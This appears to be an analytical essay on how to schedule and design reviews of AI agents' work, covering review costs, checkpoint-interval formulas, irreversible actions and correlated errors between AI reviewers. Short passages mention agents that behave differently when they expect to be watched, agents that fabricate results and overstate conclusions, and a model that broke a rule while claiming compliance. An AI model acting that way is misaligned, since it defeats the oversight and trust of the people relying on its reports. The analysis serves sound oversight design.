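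*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so sending more actions to a person can make the work less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten with an expected loss of $100 each and 90 with an expected loss of $1 each. A reviewer who sees only the ten and catches 17% of failures saves $170. A reviewer who sees all 100 and, with attention spread thinner, catches an average of 10% saves only $109 (10% of $1,090) and spends ten times as long. The cost of a review should therefore include the losses it causes by taking attention away from other reviews.

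A better approval prompt can raise d without adding reviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports show that people can't catch a failure that the prompt doesn't show, but they don't show how often approval fails, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

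### How far apart to place checkpoints

In a long task, the cost of a failure depends partly on where the reviews are. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 and nobody checks its work until step 100, it may have to redo 98 steps. More frequent reviews reduce this rework but increase the total cost of reviewing.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best compromise between checking and redoing work. In its model, a task has n steps, and each fails independently with probability ε. A check after every k steps takes as much work as v of the agent's steps and catches every error in those k steps. If it finds one, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and redoes all k steps.

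All k steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment needs 1 / (1 − ε)^k attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + v, and there are n / k segments, which gives a total of

T(k) = (n / k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

When ε × k is small, (1 − ε)^(−k) is close to 1 + εk, and the cost per finished step is approximately

T(k) / n ≈ 1 + v/k + εk + vε

The 1 is the work itself, v/k is the cost of checking, and εk is the cost of rework. The last term does not depend on k. Doubling the interval halves the cost of checking and doubles the rework. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

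k ≈ √(v / ε)

The term εk multiplies a probability by a cost, as in the original rule, but the designer now sets the cost by choosing the interval between reviews.

The exact optimum is

k = ½ × (√(v² + 4v/β) − v), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

If a check costs as much as four steps, the agent should work for about 18 steps between checks when ε is 0.01, and about 61 when ε is 0.001. The square-root approximation gives 20 and 63. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes therefore needs a little under a third as many checks.

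With v = 4 and ε = 0.01, the intervals compare as follows:

| Steps between checks | Cost per finished step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 1.63 |
| 18 | 1.46 |
| 38 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 2.84 |

Costs vary little across the middle of the table, which helps a designer who doesn't know ε. If the true error rate is 0.01, a designer who estimates it at 0.04 will check every 8 steps, and one who estimates it at 0.0025 will check every 38. Either fourfold error raises the cost only about 11% above the minimum. The square root turns a fourfold error in ε into roughly a twofold error in k, and savings on checking or rework offset part of the added cost. A tenfold error in ε raises the cost by roughly a third.

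An unknown failure rate is thus a much smaller problem here than for the $20,000 payment. A designer can start with a rough guess, count how often the checks reject a segment, and adjust the interval.

### Crashes, slow readers and imperfect checks

The square root comes from an older problem. Long computer calculations sometimes crash, so engineers save their state at intervals and restart from the last saved state. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits the first approximate solution to Young, and a refinement that includes the time needed to recover to Daly. Young's formula for the best interval is

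√(2 × C × μ)

where C is the time it takes to save and μ is the average time between crashes. As *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains, the waste is smallest when the time spent on saving equals the expected time lost to errors, which is the same balance as between checking and rework.

With C = 4 steps and μ = 100 steps, Young's formula gives an interval of 28 steps instead of 20. It is larger by a factor of √2 because it was designed for crashes, which are noticed at once and destroy half an interval's work on average. An agent's mistake stays hidden until the next check, and in Zhao and colleagues' model the agent then redoes the entire segment. Using Young's formula anyway would do little harm, since a task checked every 28 steps takes only about 3% more steps in total than one checked every 18.

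The assumption that every check takes the same effort matters more. Automated tests may take as long to run after 5 steps as after 50, but a person who reads everything the agent did takes ten times as long to review ten times as many steps. Zhao and colleagues show that if all of the effort is proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step. Longer intervals then save no reading time and only let mistakes go further.

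Most human reviews probably take a fixed amount of time plus an amount that grows with the number of steps reviewed. Suppose interrupting the reviewer takes as long as 4 steps, and reading takes half a step for each step reviewed. The formula still works if v is the fixed part divided by 1.5, or about 2.7, and at ε = 0.01 the best interval falls from 18 steps to 15. The case for long intervals therefore depends on the time an interruption takes, not on the review's total time.

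Real checks also miss errors, and Zhao and colleagues show that combining a quick, unreliable check with a thorough one can cost less than using either alone. In their example, an agent fails at 5% of 1,020 steps. A quick check costs as much as 0.2 steps, misses 1% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the good work. A perfect check costs as much as 2 steps. Using only perfect checks, about one every 5 steps, costs 1.81 steps per finished step. Using only quick checks, two on each step, costs 1.63 and still leaves a small chance of error. Using one quick check on each step and a perfect check every 51 steps costs 1.41 and leaves no errors. The example assumes that the quick check is equally likely to miss any error, which is doubtful if the checker is an AI model with the same blind spots as the agent.

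### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the checkpoint formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model had to multiply a long number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of the steps wrong in a calibration round. At that rate, 45% of chains should be entirely right without checks. In a new set of 100 chains, 51 were entirely right.

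They then counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and predicted which of several intervals between checks would require the least total work. The predicted intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, and all three predictions were correct. When a check counted as 1 step, the predicted total for checking every 4 steps was 24.4 steps per chain, and the actual total was 24.2.

This is good evidence for the formula's account of rework, but weaker evidence for its account of reviewing, because the check was a program that could calculate the right answer from the constants, and few office tasks can be checked that way. The results also contradicted the assumption of a constant error rate, since some calculations were much harder for the model than others. The predicted interval was still the best one, which is consistent with the formula tolerating an inaccurate ε.

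When errors cluster, checks at fixed intervals may come at the wrong moments. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every 3, 5 or 7 steps with checks triggered when a program detected certain events in the agent's work. Fixed intervals cost more per task on both benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The best fixed interval was competitive in accuracy on OSWorld, which has relatively long tasks, but notably less accurate on WebArena, which tests web browsing.

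Zhao and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra's work needs to be divided. They linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, with each problem depending on the previous answer, and tried several methods on the same 70 chains. With one problem per call and a check after each, the model got every problem right in all 70 chains. When it received a whole chain in a single call, it got every problem right in 64. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The single call used 1,311 input tokens per chain, compared with 3,217 for the separate calls.

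Solving one problem per call, without checks and with the whole history reread each time, was hardly better than the single call. The model got 65 of 70 chains completely right and used 35,124 tokens. The advantage of the best method must come from the checks, the shorter input or both. Whether that advantage is worth the extra tokens depends on c. The single call fails on about 9% of chains, which would matter a great deal for invoices but very little for practice exercises.

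### When a person should step in

The checkpoint formula treats every step alike and has the agent redo whole segments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) based their model on what people do when they supervise an agent. They first watched eight people use agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and the agent redid the work from that step onwards.

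The model assigns a time to each part of the cycle and a probability of success to each step, then finds the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. It leaves out the time for corrections, since the user has to correct every error wherever the checkpoints are. It also assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong until somebody intervenes.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task whose steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Their algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from the end and reuses the answers. If only step 5 remains, the expected time x includes one unit to confirm the result. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case the user spends one unit inspecting it, the agent spends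 one redoing it, and both are back where they started:

x = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + x), which gives x = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53

The algorithm then moves back a step, so that steps 4 and 5 remain. Checking after both steps takes 3.06 units on average and checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so waiting is better. Both calculations reuse the 1.53. When the algorithm has worked back to the start, the best plan is to check after steps 2 and 5, which takes about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and an error there spoils the most work.

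The plan changes if the user finds an error. For example, if the check after step 2 shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and the next check comes after step 3. The algorithm has already calculated the best next checkpoint from every position, so changing the plan only requires looking up the result.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

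Almost all of the benefit came from early errors. When the agent made an error near the start, the checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. For errors in the middle, they cut it by about 2%. For late errors, they increased it by 4.5%, because the user had confirmed several correct results before the mistake.

The study probably overstates what checkpoints would save with current agents. The simulated agents had error rates of 7% to 12.5% per step, so about two thirds of their runs should have contained an error, but the experimenters put an error in six of every seven. Zhou and colleagues found that in a simulated 16-step task, the best plan is a single check at the end once 99% of steps succeed. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the participants' time. Someone who does other work while waiting gains less from a shorter run and may lose more from each interruption. The study also had no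 group that checked every step, so it shows only that some checks in the middle are better than none.

### Steps that the agent can't redo

Both models measure the loss from a failure by how much work must be redone. They assume that after a check finds a mistake, the agent can go back and continue as if the mistake had never happened. That works for a calculation or a draft, but not for a payment or an email sent to a customer. Repeating a segment can also cause a new failure, for example if the agent pays the suppliers a second time.

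An irreversible step needs to be reviewed before the agent takes it, whatever interval the formulas give. If the checks fall after steps 18 and 36 and the agent sends money at step 25, the check at step 36 comes too late to stop the payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest that future versions require checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

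A review is worth its price when the probability that the step is wrong (p), times the cost of the error (c), times the chance that the review catches it (d), exceeds the price of the review (r). Here p should include the chance of any earlier mistake that could make the step wrong. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of failing, a wrong payment costs $1,500, and a $30 review would catch any error that affects the payment. If the last check was ten steps ago, the chance that something has gone wrong since is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The expected loss is then $143, so the review is well worth its price. If the last check was one step ago, the expected loss is $15, which is less than the review costs.

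A designer should therefore first place reviews before irreversible steps, then use the checkpoint formula for the reversible work between them. Rearranging the task may reduce the number of reviews. If the agent prepares all of a month's payments before it sends any, one review can cover the whole batch while every mistake is still reversible.

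## Failures that no single step contains

Suppose a supplier in the invoice example moves to a new bank. The agent schedules the month's payments and then changes the supplier's bank details. The amounts and dates are right, and an employee has phoned the supplier to confirm the new account. But the agent scheduled the payment while the old account was still on file, so the money goes to the old account. The agent did every operation correctly but in the wrong order. The analyst's table has no row for this mistake, and the estimated loss of $75 a month doesn't include it.

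An analyst applying the p × c rule scores one operation at a time. This works for failures that start inside an operation, but some failures arise between operations, and others have a single cause that affects many operations.

### Correct steps in a wrong plan

In HTA, the plan sets the order and conditions of the operations, and Annett describes how each type of plan tends to fail. People forget steps in a long sequence that they rarely practise. If the plan contains conditions, they may apply the wrong rule, apply the right rule to the wrong object, or follow an inadequate rule. If they have to do two things at once, they may become distracted or overloaded. AI agents also fail at conditions. In DMAIC-Bench, for example, agents ran an analysis that their own test results had ruled out.

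A plan can also aim at the wrong target. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's work before and after extra training on office tasks. In one task, the model had to calculate how often a click on a homepage led to a view of the store. Before the training, it divided clicks by store views instead of store views by clicks, which produced rates above 100%. The model noted that these rates were strange but carried on. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

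Ritchie and colleagues also imagine a company reviewing its software subscriptions to decide which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost to compare them. Each conversion is correct, but the list no longer shows that one annual contract renews automatically next week, which is the deadline the review is about.

### Steps that undo one another

Later in the same review, the agent cancels a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses. This closes the budget gap, but another tool that the company is keeping depends on the cancelled one and stops working properly.

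Suppose the agent cancels the wrong tool in 2% of reviews, and reinstating it costs $100. The expected loss from "cancel unused tools" is $2, so the analyst stops breaking that operation down. This estimate leaves out the $10,000 cost of the broken connection. The agent succeeded by the operation's own criterion, because the tool was cheap and little used. To include the $10,000, the analyst would have to know about the connection, which a tree can't record because it has no lines between separate branches.

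Similarly, in a programming task that Ritchie and colleagues examined, the model replaced some functions in a software component and confirmed that the new ones were available. It did not look for other code that still called the old ones, so that code broke.

Information can also get lost between steps. In the subscription review, the agent notices that most of a tool's activity comes from service accounts, which are for programs rather than people. It then passes on only the number of human logins, so a heavily used tool looks idle.

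These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because the subscription review is an illustration and the real runs come from tasks that the model failed before the training and passed afterwards.

### One misunderstanding behind many failures

Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in 2% of months, and the misunderstanding spoils five operations at a cost of $1,500 each. One month in 50 then costs $7,500, so the expected monthly loss is $150, or $30 per operation. If the five operations failed independently at the same rate, the expected loss would be the same, but about one month in ten would include a failure, usually only one.

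The shared cause also changes which reviews are worth their cost. Suppose a manager could catch every misunderstanding by spending $40 worth of time reading the agent's summary of its instructions before it starts. This review would save $30 on each of the five operations, or $150 in total. An analyst who judged each operation separately would reject the review, because it costs more than the $30 it saves on any one of them.

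Failures seem to cluster in practice. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, reports that 92% of the runs with bad statistics also overstated their conclusions, as did 94% of the runs with fabricated results. It attributes such clusters to a single behaviour, in which the agent gives a complete account of the work whether or not it has finished it. These percentages alone do not establish a common cause, since overstatement may also be frequent in other runs.

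### Agents that leave the analysed plan

A tree describes the plan the analyst expected, but an agent may change its plan when it meets an obstacle. In another of Ritchie and colleagues' cases, the model had to choose only second-year university courses. It wrote down this rule and correctly excluded STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added STAT1010 as an elective and claimed that every course met the rule. A reviewer who had checked the courses before the repair would have approved a list that the model then changed.

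In the invoice example, the bank might reject a $12,000 payment because it is over a limit, and the agent might split it into two. The tree has no operation called "split a payment", so nobody has estimated its probability or cost of failure. It is safer to attach important reviews to actions than to places in the tree. For example, a program can hold every payment to a new account until an employee has phoned the supplier, whatever steps the agent took before the payment. The firm can also tell the agent to submit a new plan before departing from the old one, though this relies on the agent to recognise that it is about to depart from the plan.

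An agent that behaves differently when observed may have a different failure rate in the runs it expects to be reviewed. If it fails in 0.5% of those runs and 3% of the rest, the review records will show 0.5%, however many the firm collects. Choosing runs at random solves this only if the agent can't tell which ones the firm will review.

Agents can also fail through their interaction. Suppose one agent pays invoices and another handles suppliers' complaints, and both pay the same overdue invoice. Each did its own task correctly, so an analyst who scored the two tasks separately would have no operation to record the double payment under.

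### How dependence weakens a check

Chapanis's arithmetic required uncorrelated errors, and so does any estimate that multiplies a step's failure rate by the failure rate of its check. If the step and the check each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 attempts on average. But whatever caused the step to fail may also make the check more likely to fail.

THERP, the method for estimating human error rates, corrects for this. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) divides dependence into five levels, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equation for each. In the table, N is the probability that the check would fail if it were independent of the step, and the last two columns assume that N and the step's failure rate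 are both 1%.

| Dependence | Probability that the check fails after the step has failed | Value when N = 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1.0% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6.0% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15.1% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Changing a supplier's bank details fails 1% of the time, and each failure costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $200 per change. An independent check that fails 1% of the time would reduce this to $2. If the check's failures are moderately dependent on the failures of the change, the same check leaves an expected loss of about $30, which is over the firm's $20 limit for a leaf.

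Making the check more careful hardly helps. If N falls from 1% to 0.1%, the remaining loss under moderate dependence falls only from about $30 to $29, because the equation never gives a value below 1/7. A less dependent check would help more, such as the phone call to the supplier, which uses a number that the fraudster did not provide.

According to Yang and Park, the weights in these equations had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated the dependence between pairs of actions by student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. On a scale where moderate dependence is 14% and high dependence is 50%, the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%. These figures may well be too high, because each estimate rests on 12 to 16 attempts and both actions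 in every listed pair had failed together at least once. They also concern successive actions by one person, which may be more dependent than a step and someone else's check of it.

### An agent reviewed by a copy of itself

A firm can easily have a second copy of the same model review an agent's work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two copies fail together, though both were doing tasks rather than reviewing. In 6,000 tasks, one copy of Mistral Small 24B handed its work to another. The first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When the first copy failed, the second also failed 92% of the time, while THERP's equation for high dependence would predict 69%.

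Part of the reason may be that the second copy received faulty work from the first. But copies that worked separately also tended to fail on the same tasks. Using a different model for one of the agents reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company didn't consistently reduce it further. Even with models from different companies, both agents failed on 33% of the handoff tasks, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent. Some tasks are probably hard for every model.

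*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests review more directly, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors. Adding a second such review raised the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because many of its reviews were in English and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

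Other studies find that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them.

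Asking many models and taking the majority answer is therefore less safe than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

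The evidence is more encouraging when models check work against explicit requirements. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some mistakes came from differences in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. A second model may correct such mistakes even if it would not correct a factual error that both models share.

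More copies of the same reviewer have a limited effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula from reliability engineering to show this. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes every copy miss an error, and let q be the probability that a copy misses it for some other reason. The probability that k copies all miss the error is

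γ + (1 − γ) × q^k

With γ = 10% and q = 20%, one copy misses 28% of errors, two miss 13.6% and three miss 10.7%. Adding more copies can't bring this below 10%. Adding a different model could, but it would still miss some of the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

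A copy can still be useful if it has better information than the agent had. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a reviewer can concentrate on one doubtful claim, compare several attempts at the same task, and look up a source again. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no external specification can check only whether code is consistent with itself. In the invoice example, a copy that only rereads the forged notice will probably accept it again, but it can reject the notice if it also has a record of the phone call.

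To measure how dependent a firm's reviewer is, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of the agent's own errors and 10% of the planted ones. The ratio is 4, and the reviewer catches 60% of the real failures, although a test with planted errors alone would suggest 90%. To find the agent's own errors, the firm needs a careful check by a person, or by a program that has the right answers.

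### Scoring and reviewing the whole task

A defender of HTA could reply that the method already covers the whole task, because the analyst writes down the plans and scores operations at every level, including operation 0. The probability of failure for operation 0, which is the task as a whole, is the chance that the task fails for any reason, including steps done in the wrong order or a broken connection between steps. Annett also tells analysts to pick out operations that have complex plans or need teamwork, as well as those that fail the p × c test, and notes that one action can have several effects that interact with other operations.

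This reply works only if the analyst estimates the loss from the whole task separately, using records or tests of complete runs, rather than just adding up the estimates for the leaves. With its two reviews in place, the invoice firm expects to lose $75 a month, the sum of the expected losses from its five original operations. Suppose its accounts show an average loss of $95. The extra $20 comes from poor estimates or from failures that belong to no operation, and it puts the task over its $80 limit. The comparison works best for failures that are frequent and cause small losses, because a single $20,000 fraud could distort the average for years.

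The rule also does little to help the analyst find the missing $20. If an operation's tolerance is divided among its parts and the parts account for all of its loss, then at least one part must exceed its share whenever the total loss is too high. But if some of the loss comes from the plan, every part can pass while the whole fails, and splitting the parts further won't reveal why. The analyst should therefore give the plan its own estimate and share of the tolerance.

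Looking for interactions by hand soon becomes impractical. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one office task as a tree of 53 goals, 29 of them leaves. Those leaves form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs, and the two leaves in any pair might interact. A finer tree has more pairs, so adding detail can make this part of the analysis harder.

Someone who reviews the whole task doesn't need the list of pairs, because they compare the result with the task's purpose. They can catch a wrong order, a broken connection or an unplanned repair that nobody anticipated. But a reviewer who reads a whole month's payments may miss one wrong digit in an account number, which a program that checks that step would catch. The firm needs both kinds of review, and the review of the whole task is justified only by the failures that the other reviews miss.

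The reviewer of the whole also needs evidence from outside the agent's work. In the subscription example, the agent takes its list of spending from the finance department's workbook. The list is consistent, but it leaves out subscriptions that employees pay for with their own cards, so the reviewer would also have to check card statements. In a real run that Ritchie and colleagues describe, the model read only part of a library catalogue, listed 44 history books and inspected the list without noticing it was incomplete. After the training, the model compared two views of the catalogue and found the same 347 history authors in both.

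The reviewer can compare each account number in the month's batch of invoices with the latest details the supplier has confirmed. This would reveal the payment to the old account before the agent sends it.
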